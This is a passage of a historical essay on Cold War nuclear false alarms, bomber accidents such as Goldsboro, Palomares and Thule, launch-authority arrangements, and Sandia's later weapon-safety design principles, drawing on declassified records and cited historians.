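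Only four events in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference. One was the October 1979 radar alarm off Oregon, set off by a spent rocket about to fall out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski the call was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use his remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The order in which sensors reported could help officers spot a mistake. In June 1978, a computer error in one radar system led to a seven-minute conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack was very unlikely from the beginning because this radar was among the last in the warning sequence. Other sensors should have detected real missiles first.

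### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a test scenario had got into the live warning system. NORAD's computers automatically passed the scenario to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Harold Brown's account of what followed.

NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, and the Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference. But SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from some of the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected none. The satellites had detected no launches either. Meanwhile, ten fighters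 took off, and so did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though neither Carter nor Brown was on board.

Independent sensors stopped this alarm, and the political mood probably helped. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that officers were somewhat skeptical from the beginning because tension with Moscow was low. Tension rose about six weeks later, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

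The accounts differ on how long the alarm lasted and how far it spread. Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, as do records that the National Security Archive posted in 2020. According to those records, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Minuteman crews received a preliminary warning, which could have happened without a formal change in alert. Wright says that bomber crews went to their planes, which is harder to reconcile with Brown's statement that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated. Brown had better access to the facts but also a strong reason to reassure the president.

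Nobody established exactly what had gone wrong. The press blamed a staff member for loading the wrong training tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander reported that the precise failure could not be reproduced, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger 1980).

The most famous story about that day probably describes events from a different day. In Robert Gates's memoirs, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that the Soviet Union has launched 250 missiles, then calls back to say that the number is 2,200. Brzezinski does not wake his wife, because he expects everyone to be dead in half an hour. He is one minute from calling Carter when Odom phones again to say that the other warning systems show no launches.

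The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to 9 November, but Forden puts that alarm shortly before nine in the morning. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, moved the calls to 3 June 1980 after new records were released, though he still blames the simulation software from November. June fits better, because that alarm came in the middle of the night and Odom listened in on the conference. But nothing in the detailed accounts of that night matches 250 or 2,200 missiles. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the story may combine details from more than one alarm.

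### A faulty chip in 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In May 1980, according to the official explanation, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos, so 000 missiles could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own screen never showed the false missiles because it received its data by another route, as Brown explained to Carter in the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

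On 28 May the error lasted six seconds. SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and the backup command center in Maryland showed 9,000. The only response was to begin a technical investigation.

The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. In 2023, Pavel Podvig used declassified documents to reconstruct its timeline on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The times below are Eastern and approximate.

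| Time | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC apparently has the engines shut down but keeps the crews on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
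| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a display conference; soon afterwards a screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
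| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert, a minute after the conference closes |

Officers had good reasons to distrust the screens. Hart and Goldwater report that the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. The warning also indicated that 220 missiles had already landed, but no one had noticed any impacts, which probably made it less credible.

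Accounts differ on why the alarm lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater say that the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation "way too generous," because NORAD had already judged the data false and the conference set off new precautions. Pacific Command's plane took off because of the conference and stayed in the air for several hours. Hart and Goldwater place its departure after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, while Podvig puts it three minutes before the formal answer.

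NORAD tried to reproduce the fault by running its computers as they had been on 3 June, but with a new program added to catch bad messages. On the afternoon of 6 June, SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles. The program had failed to catch the error, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. The president's command aircraft did not move this time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), and NORAD said within about four minutes that it had no confidence in the warning. SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. Podvig finds the delay hard to justify because everybody knew by then that the system was producing errors.

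SAC had a case for reacting so early, because its bombers had only a few minutes to escape a real attack and crews could shut the engines down again. Hart and Goldwater called the move prudent and stressed that sending the bombers to attack would have required many more steps. But SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. After June, he was told that under most conditions he should compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors, which seems like an obvious improvement.

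NORAD also stopped putting missile counts in its test messages and installed a screen that showed what it was sending to the other command posts. The test messages were meant to reveal broken lines, but they had given the system a new way to fail, which fits Perrow's complaint about safeguards. Podvig points out that the official explanation of random twos does not account for the 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the 6 that the Pentagon's screen showed on 6 June. In July, Brown reported that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

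### Sunlight in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995

The best-known Soviet false alarm came from satellites designed to watch the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and sunlight from clouds was less likely to confuse the sensors. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of sunlight into the satellite's sensor. The system had been operating for only about a year, and Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment.

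The system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites, later said he refused to pass the alarm to his superiors. They had repeatedly told him to expect a massive strike, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles.

Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but it depended on the false attack being small. Forden observes that if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches, Petrov's expectation that a real attack would be large would have made the warning more convincing. That expectation could also have misled him in a real war that opened with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts.

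The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) probably goes too far in crediting Petrov alone with stopping a retaliatory launch. Other people would have had to act on his report, and Forden suggests Soviet commanders might not have wanted to start a war on the evidence of one new system. Podvig also says the story is more complicated than Petrov's remark about five missiles. Still, a single officer's judgment mattered more in this alarm than in any of the others.

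On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles. To Russian radar crews, it resembled an American submarine missile that might explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. The scientists' side had given notice of the launch, but the crews evidently still thought it could be a missile. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear football", the device for consulting his military advisers in an emergency, for the first time.

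Forden's own evidence suggests that the danger was smaller than he claims when he writes that Russia was poised for a few moments to launch a full-scale attack. The rocket was flying away from Russia, and Russian satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock, so Yeltsin's display must have shown that no mass attack was under way. Relations between the two countries were also much better than in 1983. The satellites are the most likely reason the alarm went no further, though if they watched only the missile fields on land, as Forden describes, they could not have ruled out a submarine launch in the Norwegian Sea.

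### When one side's precaution is the other's warning

Only one country reacted to each of these alarms. It would have been more dangerous if the other had noticed and reacted too. Suppose a false alarm leads American crews to start their engines and a command aircraft to take off. Soviet intelligence sees real preparations, and Soviet commanders order some of their own. American officers, who may be close to dismissing the original warning, then learn that Soviet forces have gone on alert. The Soviet alert looks like independent confirmation of the attack, even though the false alarm caused it.

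How far such an exchange goes depends heavily on how tense both sides already are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each time one side raises its alert level, there is a 1 in 5 chance that the other raises its own in response. A false alarm then leads to 1.25 increases on average, counting the first. If the chance rises to 9 in 10 during a crisis, the average is 10 increases.

In March 1980, Soviet forces set off an American alarm when they fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a routine training exercise. The area that one of them might hit appeared to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that NORAD and the Pentagon's command center had then called a threat assessment conference, which was as high as the alarm went.

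A few days after the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter in a message that Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed on. Brezhnev wrote that a false signal of nuclear attack was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that such errors had to be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent." He was especially worried by reports that nobody had told the president or the defense secretary about the alarm. The world could find itself on the brink, he wrote, without American leaders knowing.

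No warning system could meet Brezhnev's standard, but his concern was reasonable. In a State Department (1979) memorandum, Marshal Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, asked whether Americans would worry if a similar false alert led the Soviet Union to scramble a dozen planes. He added that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him.

Other officials were worried about NATO, which was about to decide whether to put new nuclear missiles in Europe. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) shows they feared Moscow would use the incident to make allies doubt American control of nuclear weapons. Pentagon officials thought one draft reply was much too soft, according to another Office of the Historian document. In the final version, Washington called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable"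 and said American forces were under reliable control. Moscow answered that its concern had been "profound and natural."

After the false alarms of June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and set off a chain reaction. One official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

The most serious case of possible interaction came in November 1983, less than two months after Petrov's alarm. NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which commanders simulated a nuclear attack on Soviet-led forces. Jones and Hoffman, in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, report that the Soviet Union responded by loading fighter-bombers in East Germany with nuclear bombs and putting them on 24-hour alert. Moscow was already looking for signs of an American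 first strike. Since 1979 it had had a computer program, VRYAN, meant to estimate the risk of one, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

Experts still disagree about how close this came to war. A 1984 US intelligence estimate described the Soviet reaction as elaborate, with more intelligence flights and air units in East Germany and Poland on higher readiness, but concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. A later review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Soviet leaders did think the United States might be seeking the ability to strike first. It said Washington may have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger." Some historians who have used the newly released records agree with the board, while others think Soviet leaders never expected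 an attack.

The evidence about the aircraft is stronger than that about what Soviet leaders believed. But loaded aircraft could have alarmed NATO whatever their purpose, and NATO commanders would have had to guess why they were loaded, just as Soviet commanders had to guess the purpose of the exercise.

### Could people catch every false alarm?

In response to worries about the June alarms, Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, suggested telling the press that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. He added that there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable action because of ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater largely agreed. They wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, and that the system as a whole had worked because people had corrected the electronics.

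Brown had been more worried on 7 June, when he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious." He was still confident that nobody would take offensive action on false information, but he wanted the repairs made with "a minimum of publicity."

The alarms support part of his case. Officers recognized that the data was false, usually within minutes, and no bomber took off. But a handful of successes falls far short of showing that there was "no chance" of war. Even if every serious alarm had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in war, which is surely too high, seven in a row would still end peacefully nearly half the time.

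The officers were right in 1979 and 1980 because they could compare a bad display with radars and satellites that showed nothing. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan replied to Brown that if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time, or if relations had been more tense, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. Hart and Goldwater's figures give a rough idea of how likely such a coincidence was. In early 1980, potentially threatening detections occurred about every 63 hours. If they arrived at random, the chance of a new one during a 33-minute alarm like that of 3 June was a little under 1 percent. In a crisis it would presumably be higher.

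Sagan also objects that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual when the alarms showed deeper faults in the command system's design. Podvig similarly argues that officers had sensor data showing no attack, yet kept working through their procedures because of random numbers on a screen. The people who wrote those procedures assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, so it was easier to continue an alert than to say the machine was broken.

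Training officers to be more skeptical would help with that, but it could also make them more likely to dismiss a real attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers could have handled a genuine attack that began with stray and erroneous data. The always/never problem applies to officers' judgment as well as to the weapon's wiring.

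Bruce Blair believes that adding launch under attack to the war plan weakened older safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened. He has written that warning failures continued after 1980, although they no longer triggered alerts, which suggests that some of the repairs worked. But a mistake that got past the officers could now lead to a launch decision within minutes.

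## How did constant alert cause accidents and weaken control over launch?

A president who relied on launch on warning had minutes to decide whether an attack was real. Bombers already in the air gave him more time, because missiles aimed at their airfields would not destroy them. General Thomas Power, who took command of SAC in 1957, began regular flights of armed bombers the next year, and in January 1961 he announced that some of its bombers would be in the air at all times. The flights became known as Operation Chrome Dome.

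Crews had flown more than 6,000 of these missions by early 1961, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), and at times twelve armed bombers were in the air at once. Each mission lasted 24 hours, so the bombers had to refuel in flight. At twelve flights a day and two refuelings a flight, crews would connect a tanker to a plane carrying hydrogen bombs almost 8,800 times a year.

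The need for readiness also changed how bombs were designed. In early designs the nuclear material sat in a separate capsule, which crews usually left out of the bomb until they needed it. A crash could set off the conventional explosives, but without the capsule the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, which had the nuclear material permanently inside. These were ready for immediate use, but any crash now involved a complete bomb.

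Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero." But a Sandia study the next year described safety as a matter of "playing percentages," because a perfectly safe weapon would not be ready enough to be useful (National Security Archive, *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*, 2014).

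### Two bombs near Goldsboro

Within a week of Power's announcement, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Bickelman (1961) reconstructed the accident for Sandia in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*. During a refueling on the night of 23–24 January, the tanker crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The leak later worsened, and the plane lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. The pilot was checking that he could control the aircraft for a landing when it apparently lost part of a wing. Five of the eight crew members survived, and they reported that the bomb switches had all been at "safe" when they bailed out.

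Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each of about four megatons, fell from the wreckage. A Mark 39 could explode only after a series of steps that a deliberate drop would normally trigger.

| Part of the bomb | Its job | Bomb whose parachute opened | Bomb that fell without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pins | Hold the arming rods until the crew pulls a cord | Came out as the plane broke up | Came out as the plane broke up |
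| Pulse generator | Starts the sequence when the rods come out | Fired | Fired |
| Low-voltage battery | Powers the arming circuits | Fired | Fired |
| Timer | Gives the bomber time to get away | Ran its full 42 seconds | Stopped on impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Supplies power to fire the detonators | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | Completes the arming circuit if the crew has chosen to arm the bomb | At "safe" | At "safe" as it fell |

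The bomb with the parachute landed almost undamaged, its nose about 18 inches into the soil. A switch in the nose sent the firing signal on impact, as it would have in an attack. But the arm/safe switch had kept power from the unit that fires the detonators, so the bomb did not explode.

The Union of Concerned Scientists says that five of this bomb's six safety devices failed, but most of those five worked as designed. A timer and a pressure switch can detect that a bomb has left its aircraft and fallen a certain distance, and this bomb had done both. A mid-air breakup produces much the same readings on such devices as a deliberate drop. If six devices each failed independently in one of every 1,000 accidents, all six would fail together in one of every billion billion. But if the breakup itself defeats five of them, the chance that all six fail is 1 in 1,000.

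The arm/safe switch was the only one of these barriers that still depended on the crew's intent, and it had a poor record. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that Sandia's engineers knew of more than thirty occasions when such switches had been operated by mistake. A 28-volt signal was enough to move one. Estimating a probability for Goldsboro from that count would require knowing how many switches were in service and for how long. But Parker Jones, a Sandia supervisor who reviewed the accident in 1969, thought a short circuit as the aircraft broke up could plausibly have armed the bomb. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes his conclusion that the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role."

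The other bomb was further from exploding, although its arm/safe switch showed "arm" when the recovery team dug it up. The impact had broken the switch and turned its indicator, but the contacts had apparently never reached the armed position. A 1987 Sandia review reported that this bomb's conventional explosives had detonated. Bickelman's team had first assumed the same because the bomb left a crater nine feet across, but they then found its parts together in the hole and concluded that the explosives had not detonated.

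The cords that let the crew pull the safety pins were a weakness, because the breakup pulled them too. Power had complained about the cords in 1959 for operational reasons, and engineers already had a modification that would remove the need for them, but nobody had yet modified these two bombs.

### Palomares and Thule

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 on its third refueling of the flight approached its tanker a little too fast. The tanker's boom struck the bomber, whose left wing broke off, and four hydrogen bombs fell on and around the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven airmen died. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. One bomb fell into the sea, and its switch was still at "safe" when the Navy found and raised it after eleven weeks.

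On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on a B-52 flying near Thule, an American air base in Greenland, after the crew put extra seat cushions too close to a source of heat. They could not extinguish it and bailed out, and all but one survived. The plane hit the sea ice, where its four bombs broke up and spread plutonium. The cleanup removed 237,000 cubic feet of radioactive snow, ice and water. The crash was also a diplomatic embarrassment, because Greenland belonged to Denmark, which had a policy against nuclear weapons.

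The aircraft at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule were all on airborne alert, so these accidents were a direct result of the practice. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts five B-52 crashes under Chrome Dome. One of the other two, in Maryland in 1964, happened on a flight home to Georgia, so it may not belong on the list. The causes, such as a leak, a collision and a cabin fire, were ordinary for military aviation, but because of airborne alert the aircraft were carrying hydrogen bombs.

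### How an accident at Thule could have looked like an attack

Thule had one of the radars that would give the first warning of a Soviet missile attack. In 1960, the same radar had caused a false alarm when it detected the moon and the signals were misread as missiles. American officers expected it to be among the first Soviet targets. If SAC lost contact with it, SAC would need to know whether Soviet missiles had destroyed it or a cable had failed. SAC therefore kept a B-52 flying over the base around the clock so that the crew could report what had happened.

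On 24 November 1961, SAC lost contact with the radar station at Thule and then found that its line to NORAD was dead as well. Two such failures at once seemed unlikely unless an attack had begun, so SAC ordered its entire alert force to prepare for takeoff. The bomber crew circling over Thule then made contact with the station, which was unharmed. One AT&T switch in Colorado had failed, and the supposedly independent backup circuits did not exist.

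But the crew could only do this because a plane loaded with hydrogen bombs was flying over the radar. If one of those bombs had exploded in a crash at the base, SAC would have lost both the radar and the plane it relied on to find out why the radar had gone silent. Sagan pointed out this danger in *The Limits of Safety*. The 1959 Sandia study had already warned, in general terms, that officers might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

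A reader asked Wellerstein whether people would have mistaken an explosion at Goldsboro for a first strike. He replied that a single bomb on North Carolina, with no sign of an approaching bomber, would be an odd way to start a war. An explosion at Thule would have been much harder to dismiss as an accident, because destroying the radar there made military sense.

This disaster was still unlikely, because it required a nuclear explosion close enough to destroy the radar. The real crash happened about seven miles from the base and produced no nuclear explosion. But in the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers listed the B28, the type of bomb that broke up at Thule, among four weapons whose safety needed urgent attention.

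### The end of airborne alert

SAC ended the flights on 22 January 1968, the day after the crash. Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps* gives three official reasons: the accidents, the rising cost, and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly.

The missiles probably matter most in judging whether the flights were still worth the risk. Schelling's argument that airborne bombers let a president wait was strong around 1960, when the alternative was bombers on runways. By the time of the Palomares accident, SAC had cut the airborne force to four aircraft because it had more Minuteman missiles and better warning. If each plane carried four bombs, as those at Palomares and Thule did, the force carried sixteen. The United States had about 1,000 Minutemen by 1967 and hundreds more missiles at sea, so four bombers added very little to its second strike. The accidents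 may have determined when the flights ended, but the case for them was already weak.

Armed bombers remained on ground alert until 1991, ready to take off within about fifteen minutes, and missiles had to stay ready while technicians worked on them. In December 1964, a crew at a South Dakota silo repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse while checking the security system of a Minuteman on high alert. This fired a small rocket near the top of the missile, and the nose section, with a 1.2-megaton warhead inside, fell 75 feet to the silo floor. The warhead did not explode, but the National Security Archive (2022) notes that experts worried static electricity could set it off during the recovery. They had to persuade the Air Force to wait for people who knew the design.

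### Alert during the Cuban missile crisis

Airborne alert peaked in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. SAC flew as many as 75 armed missions a day. Khrushchev noticed, and later wrote that about a fifth of SAC's planes had been in the air around the clock. None of the missions ended in a crash, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports no Chrome Dome accidents between March 1961 and January 1964, so more flying did not always lead to more crashes.

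The trouble during the crisis came from other parts of the system. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan describes three incidents in which preparations for war created new ways to make a mistake.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm ring the signal for fighters to take off. The fighters carried nuclear air-defence weapons, and their pilots believed that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

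The next day, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an Atlas missile across the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. Apparently nobody thought to cancel it, although crews there had since put nuclear warheads on other missiles. If Soviet intelligence had known about the warheads, an observer might have mistaken the test for an attack.

On the morning of 28 October, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile was about to land near Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The overlapping radars meant for checking such reports were not operating. The office that normally warned operators about passing satellites had taken on other work because of the crisis. NORAD learned that the report was false when no explosion occurred at the predicted time.

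Soviet forces did not react to any of these mistakes, as far as anyone knows, and none brought the United States close to ordering a launch. But the crisis helped cause all three. It had put armed fighters on alert, placed warheads at a test base, and taken the people who tracked satellites away from their usual job. It had also made more people ready to believe that war had started.

### Locks, codes and the officers who disliked them

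A ready weapon could go off without orders by accident or because somebody with access used it deliberately. By 1960 the United States had spread nuclear weapons across allied countries and was about to train allied troops to use some of them, so American officials also had to worry that a foreign unit might seize one.

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters a code that higher authorities hold. Sandia engineers recommended coded controls in October 1961, along with a "two-man rule" that nobody should be alone with a weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons assigned to NATO.

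Such a lock protects against theft and disloyal crews, but it would have helped little at Goldsboro if a fault had bypassed it. It can also block a use the president has ordered, because the right code has to reach the right people during a nuclear war. If the radios in a remote bunker failed, the officer there could have a working weapon and no way to get the code.

The best-documented military objections concern related devices, but they follow the same logic. In a 1959 letter, Power wrote of balancing safety against "weapon reliability and quick reaction time." The Navy controlled some shipboard weapons by having the local commander hold a removable part, but it found this "intolerable" for submarine missiles because of the loss of readiness. Pride also played a part. Sandia's engineers tactlessly gave the name "goofproofers" to sensors they had designed to complete a missile's arming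 only after detecting a real launch, and Air Force officers replied that they had no personnel who goofed off.

Even the submarine force depended heavily on the loyalty of its crews. A safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch it by tampering with the shielding on its launch circuits. The Navy's first proposed repair was inadequate, and it eventually had to spend millions of dollars on changes.

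Drills could also weaken control. In the 1980s the Army planned computerized launch exercises for its Pershing II missile in which the countdown would stop one second before takeoff. William Stevens, a Sandia safety engineer, formally objected because he thought somebody could turn an exercise into a real launch. An Army captain, John Wagner, solved the problem with a lock in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal, so crews could keep practising for a fast launch.

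In the best-known story about resistance to codes, Bruce Blair wrote in 2004 that SAC had set the Minuteman missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros, and that they stayed that way until 1977. He said his launch checklist told the crew to make sure that no digits other than zero had been dialled in. If he was right, officers who disliked the lock had in effect left it open. The Air Force later told Congress that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

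Blair's experience as a launch officer makes his account more credible, but no public document has settled the dispute. Whether or not he is right, a launch required two officers to turn their keys together and, normally, a second crew in another control center to do the same. One person could not have fired a missile by entering zeros, as the popular version of the story claims. On Blair's account, the zeros removed the barrier that would have stopped several officers who agreed to launch without the president's authorization.

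### Who could order a launch if the leaders were dead?

A coded lock is useful only while someone with authority is alive to release the code. If Soviet warheads killed the president or cut his communications, surviving American forces might never receive an order to retaliate. Eisenhower dealt with this through predelegation, which means authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach the head of government. He approved the basic policy in 1957, and by the end of 1959 a few senior commanders had instructions for using it. They could act after an attack if there was no time to get a decision from the president or his successor. Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of the arrangement.

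Predelegation made it less attractive for the Soviet Union to strike at Washington first. But it left a general to judge, possibly alone, whether an attack was real and whether the president was out of reach. A single fault could mislead him about both. In November 1961 one broken switch cut SAC off from NORAD and Thule, and officers treated the silence as a sign of attack. A similar fault in the lines to the White House could have made a general think that he had to decide whether to launch.

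McNamara used the risk of accidents to argue against predelegation at a meeting in January 1963. According to notes that Wellerstein reproduces, McNamara described crashes in North Carolina and Texas in which "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. If one of those bombs had exploded, an isolated commander might have mistaken the explosion for an attack that authorized him to retaliate.

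Predelegation also worked against the locks. A commander with authority to fire could not do so without the code, so officials had to either give it to him in advance and rely on his judgment again, or accept that his authority might be useless.

The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system, called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on it. By his account, the leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the high command, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

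Yarynich said that Soviet planners had considered and rejected full automation for Perimeter, leaving the last step to the officers in the bunker, although Western writers often call the system a "dead hand" and describe it as fully automatic. The officers' role was an important safeguard, but Perimeter still opened a new path to a mistaken launch. If the leadership had already switched it on, an accidental nuclear explosion and a communications failure could together have met its conditions. The officers would then have had to decide whether to launch without being able to ask anyone what had happened.

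Yarynich nevertheless thought that Perimeter made war less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch on the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. He did not have to launch at once for fear of dying before he could give the order. Schelling had made much the same argument about bombers in the air.

The argument makes sense, but it depends on leaders trusting the system enough to wait, and nobody has shown that Soviet leaders would have waited. If Blair was right that launching on warning became central to Soviet planning, the Soviet generals still wanted the faster option. Perimeter also did less for deterrence than it could have, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. An American planner who hoped to paralyse Soviet forces by killing their leaders could not know that the plan might fail.

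## How did secrecy help unsafe weapons stay in service?

American officials had a better reason to keep warhead designs secret than Soviet leaders had to hide Perimeter, because a description of how a bomb works could help another country build one. But the secrecy rules also covered descriptions of how a bomb might go off by accident.

In November 1974, engineers at Sandia formally warned that several kinds of weapon on American bombers were not safe enough in a fire or a crash. The one that eventually caused the most concern, the W69 warhead on the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM), stayed on alert bombers until June 1990, sixteen days after the public first read about the problem. Thousands of people with security clearances had heard the warning by then, so secrecy may not be the whole explanation, despite the timing.

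### How charred plastic could arm a bomb

In July 1968, six months after the Thule crash, Sandia set up a department to find safer ways of designing warheads. Its manager, William Stevens, recalls a sort of bet with Jack Howard, a Sandia vice president, in his history of the work, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). ("S2C" stands for safety, security and control.) Stevens would get about six engineers and two years of funding, and if they couldn't make weapons safer by orders of magnitude, the department would close. Stan Spray led the technical work.

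The usual way to show that a warhead was safe was to list the ways it could fail and estimate the probability of each. Military contractors who did this sometimes arrived at figures like one in a hundred billion without any accident data. Stevens's staff tried the method on the circuit diagram of an imaginary electric stove, whose switches worked much like those in early American warheads. They chose a stove so that an outside contractor could help without going through security procedures. Even for the stove, Sandia's fastest scientific computer found far more possible failures than anyone could check.

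Between 1969 and 1972, Sandia's engineers also studied what heat did to the plastics that insulate a warhead's circuits. Plastic can conduct electricity once it chars, and every circuit-board plastic they tested did so within some range of temperature and time. If a bomber caught fire, current might therefore reach a warhead's detonators along a path that wasn't in the circuit diagrams.

This was especially worrying because another safety rule did not cover it. A warhead's plutonium core, or pit, sits inside a shell of ordinary explosive. Detonators set off the shell at the right points almost simultaneously, so the explosion squeezes the plutonium evenly. If a crash sets off the explosive at a single point, it squeezes the plutonium unevenly. Since 1968 American warheads have had to be one-point safe, meaning that such an explosion must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing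 a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

But a current that fires the detonators can set off the explosive at many points, as it would in an attack. In *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, a Lawrence Livermore report to Congress, Kidder (1991) warned that near-simultaneous detonations would "surely" produce a large nuclear yield in a sealed-pit weapon without a mechanical safeguard.

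### The safer design

Spray's group decided to rely on a few parts whose behaviour they could predict from simple physics and demonstrate to skeptics on a table, rather than keep trying to predict everything that might happen to a warhead in a fire. They had the basic idea by mid-1969, and it rests on three principles.

The first is isolation. The parts needed to fire the detonators sit inside a barrier, called an exclusion region, that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through switches called strong links.

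The second is incompatibility, which means a strong link closes only for a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. One strong link needs a specific coded input from the crew, and the other needs the motion of a real flight to the target. The older kind of switch at Goldsboro responded to a simple signal that a short circuit could imitate.

The third is inoperability. The warhead also contains a weak link, such as a capacitor, without which it can't fire. The weak link fails permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire hot enough to make the strong links fail will already have disabled the weapon.

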